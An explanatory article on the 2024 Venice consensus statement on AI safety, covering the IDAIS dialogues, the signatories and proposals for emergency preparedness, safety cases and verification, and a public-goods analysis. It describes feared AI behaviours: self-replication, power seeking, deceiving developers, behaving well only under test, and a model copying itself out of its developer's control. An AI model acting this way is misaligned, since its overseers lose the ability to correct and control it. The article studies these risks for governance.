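# The 2024 Venice statement on AI safety as a global public good

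## The scientists' dialogues and who met in Venice, October 2023 to September 2024

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is a declaration on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Thirty-three people signed it around the time of a meeting in Venice in September 2024. Most were scientists and policy experts from China, North America, Europe and Singapore, and three had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They asked governments to cooperate on AI safety even while competing over the technology. They proposed agreements on emergency preparedness, a framework requiring developers to show that their systems are safe, and independent research on how to check those claims.

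The Venice meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists that began in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a non-profit, organises them. At the time of the Venice meeting, SAIF was still a project of FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, California.

A global public good benefits people in all countries, no one can easily be excluded from it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. The eradication of smallpox is a standard example, because even countries that paid nothing towards it gained. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Ten such bodies formed an international network two months after the Venice meeting. In the Government of Canada's *The International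 Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they describe themselves as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". Singapore, Britain and the United States belonged to the network, but China did not. China had only local bodies of this kind that year, according to AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review*.

### Why scientists opened a channel of their own

The American and Chinese governments had an official channel on AI in the summer of 2024, though a narrow one. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, visited China in the last week of August. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, cited in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, he and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time".

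IDAIS is what diplomats call a track II dialogue, in which people from rival states meet in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their governments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, argued for holding such meetings on AI. Fynn Heide, who had studied Chinese AI policy, later co-founded SAIF with Conor McGurk. The paper appeared on the same day as the first IDAIS statement and is probably the closest thing the series has to a written rationale, although its authors admit to limited experience of such dialogues.

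Their argument starts from two facts. The United States and China are among the leaders in building powerful AI, and they get on so badly that cooperation on safety is unlikely to arise by itself. Each side may then skip costly precautions because it expects the other to skip them. A public statement from experts in both countries can weaken that expectation, since each side learns that serious people on the other side are worried, and knows that the other has learned the same. Those making this argument concede that Chinese participants will on average be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say.

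Participants in such a meeting cannot commit a state to anything, so they have to pass its results on to their governments informally. A former senior American official who took part in a separate series of US–China talks told DefenseScoop (2024) that ex-officials "just go talk to our old colleagues" and hope that their Chinese counterparts do the same. Some people in China were already interested in AI safety, an interest the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

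Guest and colleagues rely most on the precedent of the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article for the magazine Noema, Gardels draws the same comparison and credits Pugwash with contributing to the treaties that restricted nuclear tests, anti-ballistic missiles and the spread of nuclear weapons, and to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

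Guest and colleagues claim less for Pugwash. They mention two treaties, the test ban and the one on anti-ballistic missiles, and give as much attention to what went wrong. Some groups shunned Pugwash as too Communist and others as too anti-Communist. President Johnson's administration kept away for fear of political attack. The conferences also lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. Chinese scientists took little part. The comparison with AI is weaker still when it comes to ownership. Governments held the bombs that the Pugwash scientists discussed, whereas private companies build most frontier AI, so scientists who reach an agreement now have to persuade both governments and companies.

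### Ditchley Park and Beijing

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened it. Bengio and Yao are Turing Award winners, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. FAR.AI, the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre at Berkeley were partners in the event.

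Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories called "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance" critical. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, independent audits of frontier developers, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a defined red line and all its copies. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

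Gardels wrongly places this meeting at Bletchley Park, which hosted the British government's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November (UK Government, 2023). The press release of 31 October puts the meeting "earlier this month", but the IDAIS website mistakenly gives the release date as the date of the meeting.

The sentence "AI safety is a global public good" had already appeared in the second paragraph of the Ditchley statement, so Gardels is also mistaken in presenting Venice as the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. The Venice statement gave the idea more prominence and, for Chinese readers, changed its meaning. The Chinese version of the Ditchley statement uses 全球的共同利益, roughly "a common interest of the world", while the Venice version uses 全球公共产品, the economic term for a global public good.

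The second dialogue, on 10 and 11 March 2024, brought the group to Beijing, where the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was SAIF's partner. Guest and colleagues describe BAAI as a quasi-government organisation with both central and municipal funding. This time 24 people signed, 13 of them from China, and the result was a list of red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must never have. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

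- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless humans expressly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
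- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid capabilities, which testers can at least try to measure before release, while the red line on power seeking forbids conduct and does not define "unduly". The signatories called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them, and developing those methods was most of the work they left for Venice.

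On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it names none of them, so this is little more than the organisers' impression. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, as describing "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines. In July 2024 Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cited the Beijing meeting as evidence that exchanges between scientists can continue alongside geopolitical rivalry.

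In its issue on Beijing, the newsletter AI Safety in China called it notable that Zhang Peng of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance had signed the Beijing statement, since neither had voiced major concern about frontier risks before. It added that the statement did not bind their companies. The statement repeats the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety, but even a committed signatory, BAAI's founding chairman Zhang HongJiang, argued later that month for at least 10 or 15 per cent.

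### Three days in Venice

The third dialogue took place at the Casa dei Tre Oci, a Venice building owned by the billionaire philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen. SAIF hosted it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank whose co-founder Gardels wrote the Noema article. IDAIS and the New York Times, whose report is available on Portside as *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*, date the meeting 5 to 8 September 2024. FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, gives 6 to 8 September. Both IDAIS and FAR.AI describe a three-day event, so the 5th may have been the arrival day. The group released its statement on Monday 16 September.

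It is unclear who paid for the dialogues. FAR.AI's release lists the hosts but no donors. SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, and the grants it has disclosed for the dialogues came after Venice: the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026. A fuller account of the funding would have been useful, because Eaton's money had hurt Pugwash and SAIF's co-founder had helped write up that lesson.

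FAR.AI described the meeting's purpose as finding ways to enforce the Beijing red lines. According to *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), a notice from Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, the first day covered the nature of AI risks and strategies against them, with sessions on early-warning thresholds (levels of capability showing that a model may be close to crossing a red line), AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. Verification here means ways for outsiders to check what a developer or a state says about its AI systems. The consensus statement grew out of these sessions.

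On the second day, policymakers and other experts joined, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The scientists presented the statement to them and discussed how governments might act on it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had spent a decade at Google, took part remotely.

### Who signed

One stored copy of the official page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists 31 signatories for Venice but omits Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Zhang convened the meeting, and Song had signed both earlier statements, so an error in the list is far more likely than a refusal to sign. Including them brings the total to 33. The breakdown below groups signatories by where they worked, not by nationality.

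| Affiliation | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Chinese universities, institutes and companies, and one former Chinese diplomat | 12 |
| Singaporean public bodies | 2 |
| The organisers and their host: SAIF, FAR.AI and the Berggruen Institute | 6 |
| Universities, companies and other organisations elsewhere | 13 |

Four of the six people in the third row were SAIF staff. Without the organisers and their host, there are 27 signatories, and the Chinese and Western groups are nearly equal in size.

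The Chinese group was senior and close to policymaking. Yao's course at Tsinghua had trained the founders of many of China's leading technology companies. Xue Lan directs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and track II meetings reach governments through people like her. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He also led the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which the city's authorities had set up on 3 September, just before the meeting. Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also signed.

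Zhang said in FAR.AI's release that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements in forming their policies. The release gives no example, and Zhang, as a convener, is not a neutral source.

Among those from elsewhere, Bengio, Hinton and Russell brought scientific standing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, had also signed the Ditchley and Beijing statements. Robinson was new to the series, as was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

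Only two signatories held posts at companies that build frontier models. Tang Jie was chief scientist of Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua. Sam Bowman was a member of technical staff at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and also held a post at New York University. Gardels argues that only "disinterested scientists" with inside knowledge of the technology can balance the money behind it, which does not quite describe either man. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent or DeepSeek signed. ByteDance had a signatory in Beijing but none in Venice. The absent companies may have declined an invitation, but they may equally not have received one.

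Singapore was the only state whose serving officials signed. Ong Chen Hui was assistant chief executive of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and Kwok-Yan Lam headed the country's AI safety institute. Guest and colleagues had recommended bringing in third countries, partly so that fewer people would see such meetings as a contest between the United States and China. Several Chinese signatories worked at state-funded institutes that advise their government, but none was a serving government official.

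## What the Venice statement proposes

The IDAIS Venice statement opens by forecasting that AI systems that match or surpass human intelligence are likely within the coming decades, and says many experts think they are imminent. If people misuse these systems or lose control of them, the result could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and nobody has yet developed the science to control them. Because the risks are global, the signatories want states to treat AI safety as a global public good and govern the risks together.

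The statement cites no evidence for the forecast, but little of the rest depends on it. It calls on states to prepare for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale", because the risks could arrive at any time and the safety research has to come before the systems do. The claim about missing science matters more, because much of the statement would be unnecessary if developers already knew how to control such systems.

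The signatories ask states to treat AI safety as a field of academic and technical cooperation, separate from the contest over capabilities. They do not ask the United States and China to end that contest. They also do not explain how to keep the two apart, which could be difficult. For example, testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is safety research, but a rival could also learn from the result how good the model is at cyberattacks.

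They argue that cooperation can survive geopolitical tension, citing two intergovernmental summits, evidently Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024, and the AI safety institutes that followed. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as backers. China is not among them, so that document, at least, is weak evidence that rivals can cooperate.

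The Venice statement proposes that each state first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders. These authorities should then draw up a global contingency plan together. The far more ambitious long-term aim is an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks. The signatories mention this regime in only one sentence and don't explain how it would work. They ask the international community to "consider" three detailed proposals, which mostly concern the years before the regime exists.

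### Emergency preparedness

The first proposal is an international body that brings the domestic safety authorities together. It would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and tripwires. Registration requires a developer to tell its government about a model. In Beijing, the signatories had wanted registration for both models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. This would let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and give them what IDAIS called in Beijing "levers" to stem the spread of dangerous models. The Venice statement does not specify which models developers must register or what they must disclose.

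A tripwire is an observation, agreed in advance, that triggers a set response. The signatories use the word without explaining it, but the idea closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that Holden Karnofsky formalised. These commitments state that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

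With a tripwire, people can decide who will act and how without having to predict when, a point that *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes about company commitments. This suits a group whose members may disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. However, people can only set tripwires for events they have thought of. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes an event that company frameworks miss, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, and nobody knows how serious the situation is.

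Experts and safety authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans, and keep a list of verified practices up to date. Over time, the international body could set standards for verification and commit to using them to enforce each country's safety rules. States could add penalties, for example by making access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards. The Beijing version of this idea included an international audit to determine who complied, which the Venice version lacks. Restricting market access would put most pressure on companies that sell abroad, and much less on a military programme or a developer with a large home market.

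The signatories leave the body's membership and powers almost entirely open. Futurism noted that they do not say whether it would be part of the United Nations. They want it to foster dialogue, which any forum can do, and also to ensure that states adopt safety measures, which would require some authority over governments. The United States and China would probably find a forum much easier to join than a body with that authority.

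### Safety assurance

The second proposal would require developers to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. Stuart Russell had put the principle more bluntly in a 2023 release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, saying that developers who cannot show safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

The closer a model is to a red line, the more evidence of safety its developer would have to provide. Models below the early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing, while those above them would need what the signatories call a high-confidence safety case. Companies already had their own thresholds, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, and the signatories wanted to harmonise this "patchwork of voluntary commitments".

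They give no threshold values, and such values have proved hard to agree on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' published thresholds still differed substantially, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises the phrase "meaningful uplift", common in discussions of biological weapons, because it describes a real danger but gives no number that anyone could enforce consistently. The Beijing red line against systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons has the same problem.

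The signatories argue that more thorough testing would not be enough, because testing can alert people to a risk but gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A model may pass a test only because the testers did not find the right question. It may also appear to share its developers' aims only while under test, a danger that *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives as a reason to require safety cases. Some risks may not exist until after release, when a model starts to interact with users and other AI systems in ways that are hard to predict.

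A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments explain why it is true, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the arguments hold. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a company board or a regulator, acts on it. They all start by assuming that the system is unsafe. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence to build or operate a plant.

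Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a 2024 frontier model, using the idea of red lines from IDAIS. In their sketch, the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe because tests show that it crosses none of the lines. The Venice signatories want safety cases for models above an early-warning threshold, where this argument is harder to make because the model is near a red line or possibly over it. The developer would probably have to show instead that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. If applied strictly, the proposal could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models until the science improves, although the signatories do not present it that way.

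They also define a safety case more narrowly than usual, as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. They don't explain who would judge whether scientists are convinced, which matters because scientists disagree about these risks. Nor do they say how much risk is acceptable. Early-warning thresholds concern what a model can do, but a quantitative safety case also needs a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the standard procedure, in which an organisation estimates the risk and compares it with a limit set beforehand.

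As an illustration only, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It's hard to see how anyone could estimate so small a probability for a general-purpose model. Anterola and colleagues have tried to derive thresholds for cyberattacks and biological misuse from expected harm. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead.

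Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have adopted safety cases without the practice that makes them useful. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases tend to justify a release after the model is finished, on the grounds that its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A safety case should therefore begin with development and continue until the system goes out of use. Otherwise it risks becoming "paper safety", a document used to justify what the company had already decided to do.

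The Venice proposal partly meets this objection. The signatories want safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems to cover the developer's organisation, including its incentives and lines of accountability, and they want monitoring after release. But in their summary of the proposal, they require a safety case only before deployment, when developers have already made many of the important design decisions.

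The signatories call for some outside checks more firmly than others. States "should mandate" regular testing for worrying capabilities and pre-deployment audits by independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. For models above the early-warning thresholds, states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. A government could therefore follow the statement closely and still let a developer release such a model without outside approval.

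After release, monitoring could include continuous automated assessment of the model's behaviour, reports on where critical systems use AI, and a central database of incidents. Automated run-time checks would confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and would safely shut the model down if someone used it in a setting the case did not cover. National frameworks could differ, but the signatories want states to make them comparable and recognise one another's.

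### Verification and who would pay for it

The third proposal is a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would pay for independent research on AI safety and on ways to verify claims about it. Verification matters because a safety case is of little use to a foreign government that can't tell whether it is true. At first, the verification methods would let states check a developer's test results and confirm that the safeguards in its safety case are in place. Later, states might use them to check one another, including whether a state had truthfully declared its large training runs.

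A convincing inspection could expose trade secrets or state secrets. The signatories name three types of verification method: independent audits, software records of what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The chip mechanisms could be especially useful between rivals. A chip can be designed to start only with approved software and then sign a record of the work it performed. An inspector could check the signature and compare the record with the developer's declaration without seeing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes such "workload certificates" among more than 20 possible mechanisms.

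*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to whole training runs. Chips could confirm, for example, how much reinforcement learning (training by reward) a run included. Inspectors could also match every publicly available model to a declared run, and a model with no match would suggest that someone had trained it in secret. But this check would miss a model that a state trained in secret and never released.

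*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that many agreements could probably be verified, even at short notice, given substantial political will and some participation from the inspected countries. The main technical problems include better algorithms, training spread over many sites, and the difficulty of telling what a chip is doing when its owner wants to hide it. The Venice signatories say that trusted verification has allowed rival states to make agreements before, but they give no example.

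The Venice statement is inconsistent about who should pay for the research. Its summary of the proposal calls for funding from a wide range of governments and philanthropists, to keep the research independent. The detailed version adds corporations to those who should "enable" the research through the funds. It is therefore unclear whether an AI company could help finance research into checking its own claims. The statement also doesn't specify what share any state or company should pay.

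### Two published wordings

Two versions of the proposals are in circulation. Gardels printed one in Noema and described it as the recommendations "in full". The other is the official text, which the online archive AGORA has copied. Most of the differences are small, but two change what the signatories appear to demand.

| Passage | Official text | Noema |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual size of the research funds | "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development | "a third of AI research and development" |
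| What a safety case must contain | A quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe | A transparent, explainable demonstration that the design has a low probability of harm |
| The international body's role in auditing national rules | "auditing" | "eventual auditing" |
| Engineers' duty to protect the public interest | States could help by "stipulating" it | States could help by "mandating" it |

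The official text is almost certainly the final one. On 18 September 2024, two days after the statement's release, Zhang's institute reposted the organisers' announcement as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The repost includes versions labelled as the English original and the official Chinese translation. Both include the "significant fraction" and the quantitative safety case, and the English matches AGORA's copy.

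The final statement therefore has no numerical funding target, although the signatories had called for a third at both earlier meetings. That figure applied to what developers and governments spent on safety from their own budgets, which could include a company's in-house research, whereas the Venice funds would support independent research. On safety cases, the Noema wording specifies a result, a low probability of harm, while the final wording specifies a method and an audience. Neither version gives a figure for acceptable risk.

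The Chinese translation renders "safety case" in three ways, first as a highly credible argument, then literally as 安全案例, and later as 安全报告, "safety report". A Chinese official who read only the passage on expert approval might think it referred to an ordinary report.

### A hypothetical model from registration to incident

An invented example shows how the three proposals would work together. Suppose a company in country A wants to train a model called Heron. It registers the training run with A's safety authority and discloses the run's size. Midway through, a routine test finds that Heron can break into 30 per cent of a set of simulated company networks. The states in the international body have set the early-warning threshold at 25 per cent, so the company must notify the authority. Because country A has chosen to require expert approval, the company must also pause training until it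 has an approved safety case.

The company bases its case on its safeguards. Heron will run only on the company's own servers, a second AI system will watch for attempted attacks, and no customer may connect Heron to other AI agents. The objective, taken from Buhl and colleagues' sketch, is a risk below one in ten million a year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Auditors interview staff, repeat the tests and inspect the records. The experts approve the case on the condition, also from the sketch, that the company prepares a new one if it adds training that uses more than 10 per cent of the original computing power. Country B, where many of Heron's customers live, uses signed records from the chips to check that the training run matched the company's declaration.

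Three months after release, a customer connects Heron to several other AI agents anyway, and together they break into a bank's payment system. A run-time check detects that Heron is operating outside its safety case and shuts it down. The company reports the incident to A's authority, which alerts its counterparts through the international body. They activate the contingency plan, and B's authority warns its banks. If A had concealed the incident, B could have threatened to close its market to models from A.

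All of this depends on the company keeping control of Heron. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could have run a copy without the second AI system or the run-time check, and the company could not have shut that copy down. IDAIS (2023) dealt with this at Ditchley Park by extending registration to open-source copies and their derivatives, but the Venice statement does not mention open models.

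## First responses and the test of the public-good claim, September 2024 to 2025

### How the press retold the statement

The New York Times covered the Venice statement on the day of its release, in an article that Portside later republished. Gillian Hadfield warned in it that nobody had a plan for reining in AI systems that began to escape human control. If someone found in six months that models were improving themselves, she asked, "who are you going to call?" Her question shows the need for the emergency proposal more plainly than the statement does, because an official who detects a dangerous model needs to know whom to call in other countries and what those people will do next. According to the article's subtitle, the scientists wanted "an international authority to oversee artificial intelligence". The signatories did call for an international body to ensure that states adopt minimum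 safety measures, but they left the direct supervision of developers to national authorities.

Other retellings changed the central claim more. The signatories call AI safety a global public good. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) wrote in the Fortune article *AI could soon be beyond our control* that governments should think of AI itself "less as an exciting new technology, and more as a global public good". Futurism reported that the signatories wanted to align AI for "global public good", which turns an economic term into a general wish that AI should benefit people. Gardels stated the claim correctly in the title of the Noema article but then wrote of "regulating AI as a global public good". Fortune also described the safety assurance framework as a set of pledges, in which developers "would vow" not to build systems that cross the red lines, although the signatories had asked for evidence.

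If AI itself is the public good, governments have a reason to spread it as widely as possible, perhaps by encouraging developers to publish their models for anyone to copy, but they may have a reason to stop developers from publishing models if the public good is safety. Most frontier AI is not a public good in the economic sense, because developers can turn away people who don't pay and governments can restrict exports.

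Some people deliberately make the broader claim that AI itself is a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares the Venice statement with three other documents from the summer and autumn of 2024. The 21 researchers and policy specialists who signed the Manhattan Declaration that September wanted to promote AI as a global public good, by which they mainly meant shared scientific knowledge. A Chinese report from July described the ability to govern AI as the public good, and a UN advisory body named several goods, from knowledge to infrastructure. Bengio backed both the Venice statement and the Manhattan Declaration, so it is possible to support both views, but a government that says it supports "AI as a public good" has not necessarily agreed to anything in the Venice text.

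Futurism supported the recommendations but called the statement "relatively vague on what these exact risks are". That criticism is partly fair. The signatories name loss of control and malicious use but rely on the Beijing red lines for detail, and the red lines list dangerous behaviours without explaining how they would lead to a catastrophe.

Other published criticism from the time is hard to find, and so are public replies from governments or AI companies. The scarcity of replies is weak evidence of what they thought, because the policymakers who came to Venice could respond in private.

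### The response in China

Tsinghua University repeated the claim unchanged, calling AI safety a "global public good" in the headline of its notice. Several signatories work at Tsinghua, so the notice was closer to publicity than to an outside response. The phrase was also already familiar in China. Xue Lan had led the drafting of the Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, two months before the Venice meeting.

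The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its leaders present it as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study drawing on dozens of interviews, names Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi as notable figures in building the association. All four had signed the Venice statement.

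CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not, and in June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Fu said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the government. They suspect Beijing backed it largely to gain a place in global discussions.

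Singer and colleagues trace the association mainly to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. They list two earlier influences: the statement from the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park, and a one-sentence warning about extinction published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They do not credit Venice, and the timing also suggests that it was not the origin, because Chinese panellists were already enthusiastic about a national institute at a BAAI conference in June 2024.

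Even so, the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris resembles the Venice statement. The Paris document opens by arguing that summits and agreements among scientists show a will to cooperate despite geopolitical tension. The English version then calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues don't make this connection, and both terms were in wider use by 2025. But four Venice signatories helped build the association, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) of such systems but does not mention thresholds, so a Chinese official could accept it without agreeing to define a dangerous level of capability.

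The launch also exposed a disagreement between two signatories over open-source models. In an article for the South China Morning Post, Fu defended these models, arguing that people can inspect them and find problems more easily. She was directly challenging Bengio, who has warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe.

### Why states might leave safety to others

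The signatories infer that AI safety is a global public good from the global nature of the risks. This supports part of the claim, since a country can't be shut out of the benefit when someone else prevents a worldwide catastrophe. But countries may still not pay for prevention, because public goods are prone to free riding, in which each party leaves the cost to the others.

Suppose two states can each fund a safety project. Each project costs its funder 6 and gives both states a benefit worth 4 each. If only state A funds one, A loses 2 and state B gains 4. If both fund one, each receives 8, pays 6 and gains 2. But whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it doesn't fund a project, because the project would cost it 6 and return only 4. The same is true for B, so neither funds a project, although each would gain 2 if both did.

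The result depends on the numbers. If each state valued a project at 7, each would pay for it even if the other did not. Blomquist and colleagues call such states a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. The United States and China might form one, especially if the danger is as great as the signatories believe. But a state that spends on safety may fear that its rival will spend the same amount on offensive AI, a risk not included in the project's price.

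The example also assumes that the benefits of separate projects add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. What everyone gets depends on the largest single contribution for a best-shot good, and on the smallest for a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision tends to be worse for best-shot goods and milder for weakest-link goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for this in experiments in which people contributed in turn.

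Shared research is often a best-shot good. If one team discovers a reliable way to prove that a model is safe, everyone can use it, and a second team that makes the same discovery adds little. Suppose now that a project costs 3 and still gives each state 4, but only one project is needed. A state gains 1 if it pays alone and 4 if the other pays, so each would rather wait for the other to fund the project.

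Preventing a dangerous release is closer to a weakest-link good, because the least careful developer can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose that each state loses 3 units by taking precautions and gains 4 only if both take them. A state that skips them gets nothing from the other's effort, so it has no reason to free ride. It needs confidence that the other state will act, because otherwise it loses 3 units for nothing.

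AI is probably a harder case than this. If a state could earn 2 by skipping the precautions and getting to market first, it would prefer that to the 1 it gains by matching its careful rival. A developer who doesn't believe in the danger may not value the precautions at all. The more developers there are, the more likely one of them is careless. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, everyone else's care may not help much.

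### Which proposal answers which problem

The Venice research funds address the best-shot problem. If states pool their money, no state has to pay first while the others benefit. The signatories at Ditchley Park had partly anticipated this idea by asking for public and private investment and for "advances in safety shared widely", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. But IDAIS set no contributions in Venice, so a state can still wait for others to fill the funds.

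The minimum safety measures and safety cases address the weakest-link problem, because they would apply to careless developers as well as careful ones. Verification would assure each state that the other is taking precautions too. The proposal to restrict market access addresses the temptation to get to market first, which the other measures don't remove. In the example, if exclusion from foreign markets reduced the careless state's gain from skipping the precautions by 2, to zero, the state would do better by taking them.

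There is a precedent for this in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Barrett contrasts with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in *Why Cooperate?*, a 2007 book on global public goods. According to Anomaly's 2009 review, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, the Montreal Protocol imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could free-ride. Anomaly adds that the ozone problem was also much cheaper to solve, because the chemicals that caused it had inexpensive substitutes. A company that can't show its most powerful model to be safe may have no such substitute, so the penalty would have to be larger. The sanctions would also need the support of enough large markets.

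The emergency plans, by contrast, are meant to limit the damage when prevention fails. Even there, a state that hides an incident can waste the preparation of all the others. The long-term regime against catastrophic models would fall under what Barrett calls "mutual restraint", or agreeing what states ought not to do.

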